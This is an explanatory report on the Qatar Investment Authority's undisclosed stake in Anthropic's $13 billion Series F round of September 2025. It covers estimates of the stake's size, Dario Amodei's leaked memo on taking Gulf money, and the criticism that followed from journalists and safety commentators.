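# The Qatar Investment Authority's investment in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round

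## What was announced, and what was left out

On 2 September 2025, the American AI company Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion in a private funding round that valued the company at $183 billion. It named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's state-owned investment fund, as one of the investors. Neither Anthropic nor QIA disclosed how much QIA invested, and no figure had become public by early December 2026. The deal still attracted notice because Anthropic presents itself as a more responsible developer than its rivals, and because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long warned against giving authoritarian governments access to advanced AI.

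### The company, the fund and the funding round

A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company develops Claude, a family of AI models that write text and code, and sells access to them to businesses, programmers and individual subscribers. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion by August. Developers of such models were still "bleeding money", according to Bloomberg's *Qatar’s Wealth Fund QIA Plans to Back More AI Startups After Anthropic* (2025), and they funded their growth largely by selling shares.

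A company whose shares do not trade on an exchange can raise money by selling new shares in funding rounds, usually named Series A, Series B and so on. The company agrees on a price per share with one or more lead investors, who usually invest the most, and other investors then buy at that price. The post-money valuation is the price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. The fraction of the company an investor buys is the amount it paid divided by that valuation.

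Anthropic's funding rounds had grown much larger by 2025. The first, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, raised $124 million in 2021, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list of the company's main backers. Series E raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and Series F followed six months later at three times that valuation. An investor may receive only shares, or may also negotiate a role in running the company. Spark Capital, which led the 2023 Series C, gained representation on Anthropic's board.

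Qatar set up QIA in 2005 to invest its income from natural gas, and for years the fund was best known for prestigious purchases such as Harrods and stakes in Credit Suisse and the London Stock Exchange. It began investing directly in technology start-ups in 2021. IFSWF's *QIA 2025* (2025), which QIA wrote for the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, describes who directs the fund. The Amir, Qatar's hereditary ruler, appoints both the board and the chief executive. He also chairs the Supreme Council for Economic Affairs and Investments, which endorses the fund's investment policy and receives its audited accounts. The board approves major transactions and has a separate committee for investments in the United States, while the executives handle daily business.

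QIA adds in the same document that it invests "without political considerations". Stephan Roll, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, doubts such assurances. In *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, Roll (2026) examined five Gulf funds, including QIA, and concluded that they mostly do not act as direct instruments of foreign policy. But the people who manage the funds overlap with those who direct policy, and the funds' decisions are so opaque that outsiders often cannot tell an economic motive from a political one. Roll's finding concerns the funds in general and does not establish why QIA invested in Anthropic, but it does mean that QIA's stated motives are hard to check.

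Even the fund's size has to be estimated. Bloomberg used $524 billion in September 2025, close to a figure that the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute, a private data firm, gave that year. The same week, Maceda put it at about $557 billion in an article for the business site Zawya. By mid-2026, Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* put it at more than $580 billion. Universal Asset Owners' *Sovereign Wealth Funds* gives a range of $510 billion to $600 billion for 2025 and 2026, and attributes the spread to currency movements and different ways of valuing rarely traded assets. By any of these estimates, the entire $13 billion round equaled less than 3% of QIA's assets.

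### The announcement of 2 September 2025

Anthropic named the investment firm ICONIQ as the leader of Series F, with the fund manager Fidelity Management & Research Company and the venture capital firm Lightspeed Venture Partners as co-leads. It also listed 19 "significant investors" in alphabetical order, from Altimeter to XN. QIA was fourteenth, between the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the private equity firm TPG, but because the list is alphabetical, its position doesn't indicate how much it invested.

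The word "significant" doesn't help much either, because Anthropic did not define it and gave no sum for any of the 22 investors it named, including the leads. It also wrote that the significant investors "include" the 19 that were not leads, so there may have been others. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, was listed in the same way as QIA, and by November 2026 CNA had published *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). GIC had led a later round by then, so its holding in September 2025 is unclear too. Still, readers could not use the list to distinguish a future major shareholder from a minor one.

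QIA published its own statement the same day, from San Francisco and Doha. The only news it added was that QIA "has invested in Anthropic" (QIA, 2025). Most of the rest was Anthropic's text with small changes, such as "unprecedented velocity" in place of Anthropic's "continued momentum". QIA reprinted a long quotation from Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, but included none from anyone at QIA. It gave the round's total and the valuation, but did not disclose how much it had invested, either as a sum or a percentage, or whether the shares came with any rights.

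The Qatar News Agency's version, which The Peninsula ran the next day as *QIA participates in Anthropic’s Series F fundraise of $13bn* (2025), doesn't give an amount either. Two business outlets noted the omission at the time. Maceda reported that QIA had confirmed the investment without disclosing the amount, and bne IntelliNews also reported, in *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025), that the stake was undisclosed.

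QIA said more about why it wanted the shares. Mohammed Al-Hardan, the fund's head of technology, media and telecommunications, told Bloomberg that Anthropic had "definitely found its niche in the enterprise." A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that QIA saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and in generating code (*Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round*, 2025). The same person said the fund regarded large language models as infrastructure for other AI products, much as cloud computing and mobile networks are for today's software.

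Bloomberg noted that QIA was the only Gulf investor listed in the new round and that Middle Eastern funds had not taken part in Anthropic's earlier rounds. Amodei had prepared his staff for such a change in a July 2025 memo.

### How large the stake could have been

The published figures limit how much of Anthropic QIA could have bought in the round. Thirteen billion dollars is 7.1% of $183 billion, so all the Series F investors together, including QIA, bought about one fourteenth of the company. A 5% stake would have cost about $9.15 billion, or 70% of the round, leaving under $4 billion for the three leads and the 18 other significant investors. A purchase that large is hard to believe, since Bloomberg reported that QIA did not lead the round.

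Lead investors usually invest the most in a round, which suggests a tighter limit. If the leads, ICONIQ, Fidelity and Lightspeed, each invested at least as much as QIA, then QIA contributed at most a quarter of the money. That is $3.25 billion, or about 1.8% of the company. QIA could have invested more if this round was an exception.

Spending estimates from Global SWF, a data firm that tracks state-owned investors, suggest a different kind of limit on the size of QIA's stake. The firm estimated that QIA put $4 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. That amount would have bought 2.2% of Anthropic, but QIA also backed several other AI companies that year. A 1% stake would have taken $1.83 billion, nearly half of the estimated total. However, Global SWF compiles its figures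 from outside the funds, and if it had to guess QIA's part in the Anthropic round, any error in that guess would also affect the total.

Al-Hardan's description of how QIA usually invests suggests an even smaller investment. He told Bloomberg that the fund takes minority positions in start-ups, holding less than 15% of the equity. It typically puts in about $100 million per deal and sometimes as little as $25 million. An investment of $100 million would have bought 0.055% of Anthropic. The 15% ceiling doesn't help estimate QIA's stake, because 15% of Anthropic would have cost more than twice what the company raised.

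| Sum invested | Share of Anthropic | Share of the round | What the sum corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 0.014% | 0.2% | A small technology deal for QIA |
| $100 million | 0.055% | 0.8% | A typical technology deal for QIA |
| $591 million | 0.32% | 4.5% | An even split among the 22 named investors |
| $1 billion | 0.55% | 7.7% | Ten typical deals |
| $3.25 billion | 1.8% | 25% | The most QIA could pay without exceeding any lead |
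| $4 billion | 2.2% | 31% | Global SWF's estimate of QIA's AI and digital investment in 2025 |
| $9.15 billion | 5% | 70% | A 5% holding |
| $13 billion | 7.1% | 100% | The whole round |

Al-Hardan's $100 million figure described QIA's usual practice, and there are reasons to think it invested more in Anthropic. He allowed for exceptions and named one, a "significant check" in 2023 for the software firm Databricks, which like Anthropic was large and well established for a start-up. QIA's new chief executive, Mohammed Al-Sowaidi, wanted bigger deals. An investment of $100 million would also have been less than 1% of the round, which is small for one Anthropic called "significant", though the company may have used the word generously. The most likely range seems to be between $100 million and $1 billion, but this is inferred from circumstances, and a few billion dollars remains possible.

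The fund also had a reason to keep its investments small. In 2023 it had backed Builder.ai, a British start-up that promised to make apps with little or no coding, and it held a seat on the board. The company collapsed two years later, after investors discovered that its former chief executive had allegedly inflated sales. Bloomberg reported that, in the wake of that loss, QIA "now" makes smaller deals and takes minority positions. Al-Hardan declined to discuss Builder.ai.

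QIA did not disclose how much it invested in Anthropic, but little can be inferred from that alone, because it usually omits its own contribution when it invests in young technology companies. Its announcements for these deals usually give only the total from all investors, such as $275 million for the chip designer d-Matrix, $575 million for the maker of WHOOP fitness bands and $3.9 billion for the data centre company Crusoe. For some other deals, the announcements in QIA's *Newsroom* include its own contribution, such as $535 million for the Colombian power generator ISAGEN and €432 million for the German utility RWE.

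Later disclosures have not shown how much QIA invested in the September 2025 round. When QIA (2026) announced in May 2026 that it had invested in Anthropic for a third consecutive round, it again gave the round's total but not its own contribution. The Reuters list of key investors, published in October 2026 as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, does not include QIA. This does not show that QIA's holding was small, because the list also omits MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor with a large holding. Varghese, in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reported that MGX put its unrealised gain at about $20 billion after the shares began trading. No comparable figure for QIA has surfaced.

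### QIA's other American commitments

The Anthropic purchase was part of a much larger plan. QIA intended to invest $500 billion in the United States over a decade, an average of $50 billion a year. Semafor described the total as nearly equal to the fund's entire assets at the time. Al-Hardan expected his team to make as many as 25 technology deals a year, compared with 10 to 15 previously. At the typical $100 million each, 25 deals would total $2.5 billion, a twentieth of the annual average, even if all were American. Most of the pledge therefore has to go to investments larger than start-up stakes, and Al-Sowaidi's plans included data centres, health care and listed companies.

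One of those larger commitments followed within weeks, on 25 September 2025, when QIA announced a partnership with Blue Owl Capital, an American asset manager, to build up data centres for the big cloud computing companies. This time a figure came out. Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) reported that QIA was committing about $1 billion in new equity.

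That month, QIA also joined a round of more than $10 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025). The fund had already invested in xAI in late 2024. Al-Hardan told Bloomberg that QIA would keep considering investments in AI model developers, and that he expected each to "evolve differently" and eventually find its own profitable business.

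## Anthropic's reasons for taking Gulf money

Amodei explained his reasons to Anthropic's staff in a Slack message on 20 July 2025, about six weeks before the company announced Series F. WIRED obtained the message and published parts of it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although he disliked some of the consequences. In 2024, the company had turned down Saudi money, and Amodei had published an essay on the need to keep powerful AI out of authoritarian hands.

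### What Anthropic had refused in 2024

The refusal arose when FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, needed to sell the Anthropic shares it had bought for $500 million in 2021. By early 2024 it held 7.84% of the company, worth about $1 billion, according to *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*, a Reuters report published by Dunya News. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic was considering several sovereign wealth funds as buyers but had ruled out Saudi Arabia. One of CNBC's unnamed sources said executives gave national security as the reason, according to The Block's summary of the report.

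Anthropic did not rule out all Gulf investors. FTX agreed to sell nearly two thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, and the largest buyer was an investment company aligned with Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. BTW Media put that company's purchase at nearly $500 million. At the price FTX accepted, this was roughly 3% of Anthropic, probably a larger stake than QIA bought in September 2025.

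But none of that $500 million went to Anthropic, because FTX was selling existing shares. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) could therefore still describe Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic itself would ask Gulf governments for money and spend it.

Amodei's public position was broader than the Saudi refusal. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on what powerful AI could do for the world, argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which such AI arrives. Otherwise, authoritarian states might overpower them, or use AI for surveillance and propaganda against their own people. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries'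 access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its aims.

The strategy covers who controls the hardware and who leads in the technology, but it has no rule about who may own shares in an AI company. Scaling up quickly takes a lot of money, so a supporter of the strategy could favour Gulf investment if it helped an American company stay ahead and gave the Gulf states no control over the technology. Amodei's memo made roughly that case.

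### The case in the memo

Amodei began by estimating the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more", as quoted by Kurko (2025) in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. That was more than investors had thought all of Anthropic was worth four months earlier. He argued that access to this capital would be a very large benefit to a company trying to stay at the frontier, among the developers of the most capable models. Without it, he wrote, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier."

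This argument matters only if Anthropic should be at the frontier. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. On that view, falling behind would barely slow the technology and would leave its development to companies Anthropic considers less careful. A reader who thinks that Anthropic's presence speeds up the race, or that its models are not much safer than its rivals', has less reason to support taking Gulf money to keep it at the frontier.

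The memo's next argument was about competitors, several of which already had large deals in the region. An Emirati state-owned investor was backing OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project, Stargate. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi government, had announced it was buying 18,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. Kurko notes that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined President Trump on his tour of the Gulf in May 2025, but nobody from Anthropic did.

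The American government was also loosening its limits on foreign access to American chips. According to *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026), Trump rescinded the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Biden-era rule that regulated that access, on the day he arrived in Riyadh.

Amodei called the situation a "race to the bottom", in which companies gained an advantage by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East." If all the leading companies had refused Gulf money, none would have lost ground to the others. Once some accepted it, a company that held out would fall behind, and the Gulf states would still get their shares and chips from its competitors. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was now "stuck with it as an individual company" and should make up some of its disadvantage "while remaining less objectionable". He regretted that the company was in this position.

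This is a collective action problem, and Amodei had a point that one company's abstention would achieve little. However, every competing company can make the same argument about the others. "Less objectionable" is also a weak standard, because it gets easier to meet whenever a competitor does something worse. Amodei needed a limit that did not depend on his rivals' behaviour, because otherwise the argument could justify any deal.

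### Investment versus infrastructure

He chose to accept money but not to put the means of running AI under the control of authoritarian governments. Anthropic would seek a "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" investment, which would give the investors no leverage over the company. The American Bazaar reported that he warned in the memo against handing authoritarian governments the supply chain of data centres and chips, because they could use AI to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies.

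If relations broke down, a government that owned a small number of shares would have a claim on part of the company's value, but no machines and no copy of the models. A government with a large data centre on its territory could send in soldiers to seize it. Amodei writes in his later essay that such a state could expropriate the data centre and use the AI systems running there for its own purposes. He considers this danger smaller than the one from China, which develops its own advanced models, because running a model on seized machines does not give a country the ability to build the next one.

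Under the memo's rule, Qatar's money could still help pay for computing capacity, as long as Anthropic did not place that capacity in Qatar. Anthropic (2025) said it would use Series F to expand its capacity to meet demand from businesses, as well as for safety research and international expansion.

Amodei also called serving the Middle East commercially a "pure positive", provided that Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy, according to *So Much for Ethical AI*, Tangermann's hostile article on the memo. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Benzinga that the company believed in sharing the benefits of AI and served the Middle East in line with its usage policy. That statement defended selling to the region, which was less controversial than taking its governments' money.

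In the memo, building no data centres in the region was a condition for doing business there. Amodei's later public writing is less strict. *The Adolescence of Technology* acknowledges some arguments for building large data centres in countries with "varying governance structures", particularly if companies from democracies control them. He writes that these data centres could help democracies compete with China and pose little risk unless they are very large. He still urges caution about building very large ones where the rule of law is weak.

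### The costs Amodei accepted

The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes Amodei telling his staff that the investment would probably "enrich dictators". Governments that owned Anthropic shares would profit if the shares rose in value. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote. But he rejected the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success", which he thought would be hard to run a business on.

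Taken literally, that principle is close to unworkable, because a company would have to investigate every customer and shareholder, and a publicly traded company cannot choose who buys its shares. But Anthropic could have adopted a much less demanding rule, such as refusing to sell new shares to authoritarian governments. Its exclusion of Saudi Arabia in 2024 was a rule of this kind, and the company had kept growing. The impossibility of keeping every bad person from benefiting doesn't determine whether Anthropic should have sold shares to a particular government, so Amodei had to justify that decision by the size of the benefit.

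He also expected bad publicity, which he called a "comms headache". He complained that journalists were "always looking for hypocrisy" and understood substantive issues poorly. He answered the charge of hypocrisy by distinguishing investment from infrastructure. He had opposed giving authoritarian governments AI hardware, and he still did.

The most serious risk Amodei identified was that Anthropic might lose some independence. An investor with no vote and no board seat can still have influence if the company hopes it will invest again. Amodei wrote that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could give Gulf investors "some soft power", making it a bit harder to resist their requests. He also worried that Anthropic might have to agree to some of the things it wanted to avoid to get the largest possible investments.

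He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without such concessions and then, as The American Bazaar quotes him, "hold firm if they ask". This is a sensible negotiating plan, but it depends on the resolve of whoever is running the company when a request comes. Refusing would also be harder if Anthropic had already planned its spending around the next Gulf investment.

### How much did Anthropic need the money?

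The argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money looks weak for Series F alone. If QIA put in $1 billion, the top of the likely range, the other investors supplied $12 billion. Even if QIA put in $3.25 billion, they supplied $9.75 billion, nearly three times what Anthropic had raised in March. Some of them might also have bought QIA's shares if it had not invested.

An additional bidder can be useful even when a company could raise the money elsewhere, because competition for the shares pushes up their price. Series F valued Anthropic at $170 billion before the new money, so the round's investors received 7.1% of the company for their $13 billion. If the valuation had been a tenth lower without Gulf interest, at $153 billion, they would have received 7.8% for the same sum. Existing shareholders would have owned less of the company, but that would hardly have stopped Anthropic from developing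 frontier models.

However, Amodei was thinking beyond one round, and he was right that staying at the frontier would take far more money than Anthropic had raised before. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, in a round led by Singapore's GIC and the American investment firm Coatue, according to QIA (2026). In May it raised another $65 billion, in a round led by Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Together with Series F, that made $108 billion in under nine months, slightly more than Amodei's lower estimate of all the capital available in the Middle East.

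He seems to have underestimated how much money he could get elsewhere. No Gulf fund led any of the three rounds, and the company went public in November 2026. Varghese's *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?* (2026) puts its initial public offering at $81.3 billion, and Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026) reports that it was the largest on record.

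These later successes are not a clean test of the argument, partly because Gulf investors took part in the fundraising. QIA bought shares in all three private rounds, and MGX was a major winner from the listing, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026). QIA's contributions are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the rounds would have raised without them. Amodei also had to decide in July 2025, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue was around a tenth of the $47 billion it would pass the following May. He could see sales growing fast, but he could not count on investors offering $65 billion in a single round.

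The most defensible version of his argument is therefore that access to the Gulf's large pool of capital made a funding shortage less likely. Anthropic did not know how much money it would need or whether its usual investors would supply it. This is a good reason to establish a relationship with Gulf funds, but it is a weaker claim than saying Anthropic needed QIA's money in September 2025.

The argument from need is also in tension with Amodei's answer on soft power. The harder Gulf money was to replace, the more reason Anthropic had to take it, but also the harder it would be to refuse an investor's requests. His position is strongest if the Gulf investment was large enough to help but small enough that Anthropic could do without it. QIA's probable share of Series F fits that description fairly well.

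### What QIA said it wanted

QIA gave commercial reasons for investing. Its head of technology and a person familiar with the deal told reporters that the fund was interested in business software and code. In a LinkedIn post, the fund said the investment would help Anthropic "accelerate its mission to build reliable AI systems", according to W.Media's *QIA invests in Anthropic as part of US$ 13 billion fundraise* (2025). QIA also said in the post that it would keep backing large, innovative companies with proven business models and exceptional management.

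When QIA bought more shares in February 2026, it described a strategy of partnering with "category-defining" technology companies in software, advanced computing and digital infrastructure. It did not mention a data centre in Qatar, special access to Claude or a role in running Anthropic, either in that announcement or in its May 2026 statement. In both, it offered "patient capital" to support companies "through multiple stages of growth". This was attractive to a company with Anthropic's expenses, and it also held out the prospect of future money, which Amodei had identified as a source of soft power.

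## Objections from the press and safety commentators

Most of the criticism of Anthropic's Gulf fundraising came in July 2025, after WIRED published parts of Amodei's memo. When Anthropic announced QIA's investment in September, the press mostly treated it as business news. Later critics wrote mainly about Abu Dhabi, whose fund MGX became a shareholder in 2026. Little published criticism addressed QIA's stake specifically, so the case against it consists largely of objections to Gulf state money in general.

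### Reactions to the memo and the announcement

Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic* was the harshest response to the memo. He pointed out that Anthropic says it based Claude's "constitution", its written principles for the model's behaviour, on sources that include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He objected that the company had told its chatbot to value freedom and equality but was now asking monarchies for money. He called this a "major reversal" after the refusal of Saudi funds, and accused Amodei of trying to "twist the narrative" by distinguishing investment from infrastructure. He did not explain what was wrong with that distinction. His examples of abuses, such as the torture of immigrant workers, concerned the United Arab Emirates, and he mentioned Qatar only as one of the two countries Anthropic was approaching.

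The Decoder made the same point more soberly by quoting the memo next to Amodei's 2024 statement that democracies must set the terms for powerful AI. Kurko also quoted that statement but focused more on soft power, and noted that Amodei did not consider a "purely financial" investment foolproof protection.

In September, the coverage turned to competition among the Gulf states. Bloomberg wrote that the stake was "vaulting Qatar into a race", and the Circuit's *Qatar backs Claude AI-maker Anthropic in $13B funding round* (2025) reported that Qatar was now competing harder with neighbours that had put billions into rival AI companies. Semafor discussed the deal alongside QIA's plans to invest in the United States.

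Criticism on human rights grounds continued after the announcement, but it was still aimed at the memo. *Money doesn't stink* (Sakif K., 2025), a left-wing opinion piece, appeared on 24 September, three weeks after QIA's investment became public. It contrasted Anthropic's promise to serve "humanity's long-term well-being" with the conduct of the Gulf monarchies, including the killing of opposition journalists. Sakif K. wrote that Anthropic wanted money from the UAE and Saudi Arabia in particular, but Amodei had written about the UAE and Qatar, and the company had turned the Saudis down.

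### Did Anthropic break a principle?

The strongest charge of hypocrisy starts from 2024, when Anthropic's executives reportedly ruled out Saudi money because of national security. Qatar, like Saudi Arabia, is a hereditary monarchy whose ruler controls its sovereign wealth fund. If an authoritarian government's ownership of Anthropic shares was a security problem in 2024, a critic can reasonably ask why it was acceptable a year later. The need for money doesn't answer that question, because a principle does little to constrain a company that will drop it when keeping it becomes expensive.

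In Anthropic's defence, Amodei's 2024 essay set no rule about who could own shares in an AI company. A company could also consider one monarchy a greater security risk than another without contradicting itself, although it would help if the company gave its reasons.

Anthropic's sale of shares to QIA disappointed a reasonable expectation that its executives had encouraged by citing national security in 2024, but it did not break an explicit public promise. Amodei's main answer to the charge was in a private message that became public only through a leak.

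In November 2025, some AI safety commentators cited the Gulf money in a much longer argument that Anthropic's leaders could not be trusted to keep their commitments. They presented it as one more case of the company giving way when a commitment became inconvenient, but gave more space to its lobbying on AI laws and to an alleged assurance to early backers that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Other commentators found the argument one-sided. They replied that leaders of AI companies sometimes have to change their minds, and that a good critic would state what standard Anthropic should meet and then compare its conduct with that of other companies.

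By that test, the Gulf investment is fairly weak evidence of bad faith. OpenAI and xAI also took money from the region, and Amodei told his staff plainly what he was doing and why he disliked it. But Anthropic had claimed to be better than its competitors, so pointing out that they did the same doesn't help its case.

### The Intercept's charge of a double standard

The most detailed later criticism appeared in The Intercept on 6 June 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, responded to a policy paper that Anthropic had published in May. That paper argued that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", and described how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. Biddle objected that Anthropic did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which he called a "repressive and authoritarian monarchy",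 owned part of the company. He concluded that Anthropic was "as calculating and ethically flexible as any of its competitors".

He also doubted that the policy paper was really about repression. He wrote that the United States already uses AI for intelligence, for war and against ethnic minorities, and that AI companies talk about a race with China because it helps them resist regulation. Anthropic declined to comment on the article, and MGX did not respond.

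A defender of Anthropic could say that China and Abu Dhabi pose different problems. China develops its own advanced models and competes with the United States for the lead, whereas Abu Dhabi had bought a minority stake in an American company. Anthropic could therefore want democracies to stay ahead of China and accept Emirati money without contradicting itself. But its case had been about authoritarian regimes in general, and it had objected to what they do to their own people, so it should have explained why it was comfortable with authoritarian shareholders, for which a few sentences from Amodei's memo would have been enough.

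Much of this also applies to Qatar. QIA belongs to an authoritarian monarchy too, and by June 2026 it had bought shares in three consecutive rounds. Biddle's complaint that Anthropic seldom acknowledges its Emirati owner applies less well to QIA, because Anthropic named QIA when it announced Series F and QIA has publicized its purchases.

The concerns about MGX's connections are specific to Abu Dhabi. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, and one of its two founders is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate. MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. The worry that an investor might pass what it learns about Anthropic to a security service or a competing AI developer therefore applies more directly to MGX than to QIA. QIA has also invested in xAI, so the concern about competitors partly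 applies to it too.

### What Qatar stood to gain

Amodei had conceded that Gulf investors would profit if Anthropic did well. Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for its stock market listing in November 2026, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. That is about 8.2 times its $183 billion valuation in Series F. If the number of shares had stayed the same, $100 million invested in September 2025 would have grown to about $820 million.

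Anthropic sold new shares in two further private rounds and in the listing itself, which reduced the fraction of the company that earlier investors owned. The $820 million is therefore an upper limit, assuming that both valuations count shares in the same way. If, for illustration, there were a quarter more shares by the time of the listing, the investment would have been worth $656 million.

| Invested in Series F | Upper limit at the listing price | With a quarter more shares |
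|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $820 million | $656 million |
| $1 billion | $8.2 billion | $6.6 billion |
| $3.25 billion | $26.6 billion | $21.3 billion |

The first two rows cover the likely range for QIA's investment, and the third is the most it could have paid without exceeding any of the lead investors. These gains are on paper and exclude the shares QIA bought in 2026. Varghese put MGX's gain at about $20 billion. MGX first invested at a higher valuation, so it must have put in far more than $1 billion to gain that much.

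Qatar was already so rich that even a large profit on Anthropic would add little to its wealth. A profit of $720 million on a $100 million investment is about 0.12% of QIA's assets in mid-2026, and a profit of $7.2 billion would be 1.2%. If Anthropic had refused the money, QIA would also have invested it somewhere else, perhaps by putting more into xAI. Anthropic therefore added only the difference between this profit and what the fund would have earned instead. Few investments grow eightfold in 14 months, so most of the profit was probably a real addition, though nobody could have relied on that in September 2025.

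Given Qatar's income from natural gas, a gain of this size seems unlikely to change what its government can do at home or abroad. Some critics would reply that the amount doesn't matter, because a company shouldn't go into business with a repressive government at all. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it should object just as much to the many other Western companies in which QIA owns shares.

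### Whether one exception led to others

Later events were consistent with the fear that the first Gulf investment would make the next one easier. In October 2025, Amodei met representatives of MGX during a tour of the Middle East to discuss raising more money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025) noted that this was barely a month after Series F, though one of its sources stressed that the talks were preliminary. In February 2026, MGX joined the $30 billion round as one of five co-leads, ranking below the two main leads. Until then, QIA had been Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer, according to EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic*. Both funds invested again in May, when QIA presented its purchase as a sign of "long-term commitment".

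In nine months, Anthropic went from one known Gulf state investor to two. It had listed one Gulf fund among its 19 "significant investors", and it then gave another a leading role. It was also getting used to Gulf money, which would make refusing it later more awkward.

The sequence is less damning given the memo, which shows that Amodei already planned to seek money from both the UAE and Qatar. The later deals carried out that plan and would probably have happened even if QIA had stayed out of Series F. The evidence for a slippery slope would be stronger if Anthropic dropped one of the limits Amodei had set, for example by building a data centre in the Gulf or giving an investor privileged access to its models. His later public writing softened the first of these limits by saying that such a data centre might be acceptable, which gives the objection some support, but much less than building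 one would.

Other commentators wanted the United States to accept more from the Gulf. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argued in a 2026 report that the region's appetite for scale and speed gave Washington "an external accelerator", as quoted in Fortune's *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026). He was writing about spending on AI infrastructure, so his argument supports deals that go further than the share sales Amodei defended. It won't persuade people who think AI is already advancing too fast.

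### Money from a state

The safety commentators who criticized Anthropic in November 2025 argued that its need to raise money again would tempt it to consider investors' wishes when it lobbied on American chip export controls, chose where to build data centres, and decided which countries got early access to new models. A government that invests in Anthropic may care about these matters, while a pension fund mainly wants its shares to rise in value. The commentators thought formal safeguards would not help much if executives anticipated what investors wanted and acted on it without being asked.

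Some critics did not believe Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would resist pressure from investors. As evidence, they said that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had already influenced the company's lobbying on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

However, Amazon is a poor guide to what QIA could achieve. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to Claude, so a dispute could disrupt Anthropic's daily business. Anthropic could have replaced QIA's probable contribution to Series F much more easily. MGX seems to have invested more, so the objection applies more strongly to it. This kind of influence is also hard to detect from outside, so a lack of visible concessions would reassure these critics only a little.

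### Qatar's ties to Hamas

One objection applies to Qatar more than to its neighbours. Qatar has for years hosted political leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian group that the United States lists as a terrorist organization. This became a problem for QIA after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The Information, a technology news site, reported late that year that the connection could hamper the fund's technology ambitions. The investment firm Coatue Management was among those that abruptly cancelled plans to speak at a conference Qatar was preparing in Doha for founders and venture capitalists.

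The same concern could be raised about Anthropic. Some of its profits would go to a government that shelters Hamas officials, and if QIA gained influence over the company, Qatar's foreign policy might shape how the fund used that influence. This argument seems to have played almost no part in the debate about the Series F investment. The critics of the memo wrote about dictatorship and human rights, and Biddle wrote about Abu Dhabi.

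Qatar's defenders point out that American governments have relied on its contacts with Hamas to negotiate ceasefires and hostage releases, and that Qatar hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East. They see those contacts as part of its work as a mediator and do not think they make it an adversary of the United States. People who think Qatar has protected Hamas will not accept that, but they object mainly to Qatari foreign policy, which a small shareholding in Anthropic would hardly affect.

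Investors did not stay away from Qatar for long. Bloomberg observed in late September 2025 that Qatar was keeping its economic priorities separate from tensions in the region. Coatue, which had pulled out of the Doha conference two years earlier, bought shares alongside QIA in Series F and later co-led the February 2026 round, in which QIA invested again.

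## Whether the stake gave Qatar any say in Anthropic

No public evidence shows that QIA received any formal power over how Anthropic is run when it invested in Series F. Nobody from the fund sat on Anthropic's board at the time, and any votes its shares carry are too few to decide anything. A contractual right to information is harder to rule out, as is the informal influence of an investor who might provide more money later.

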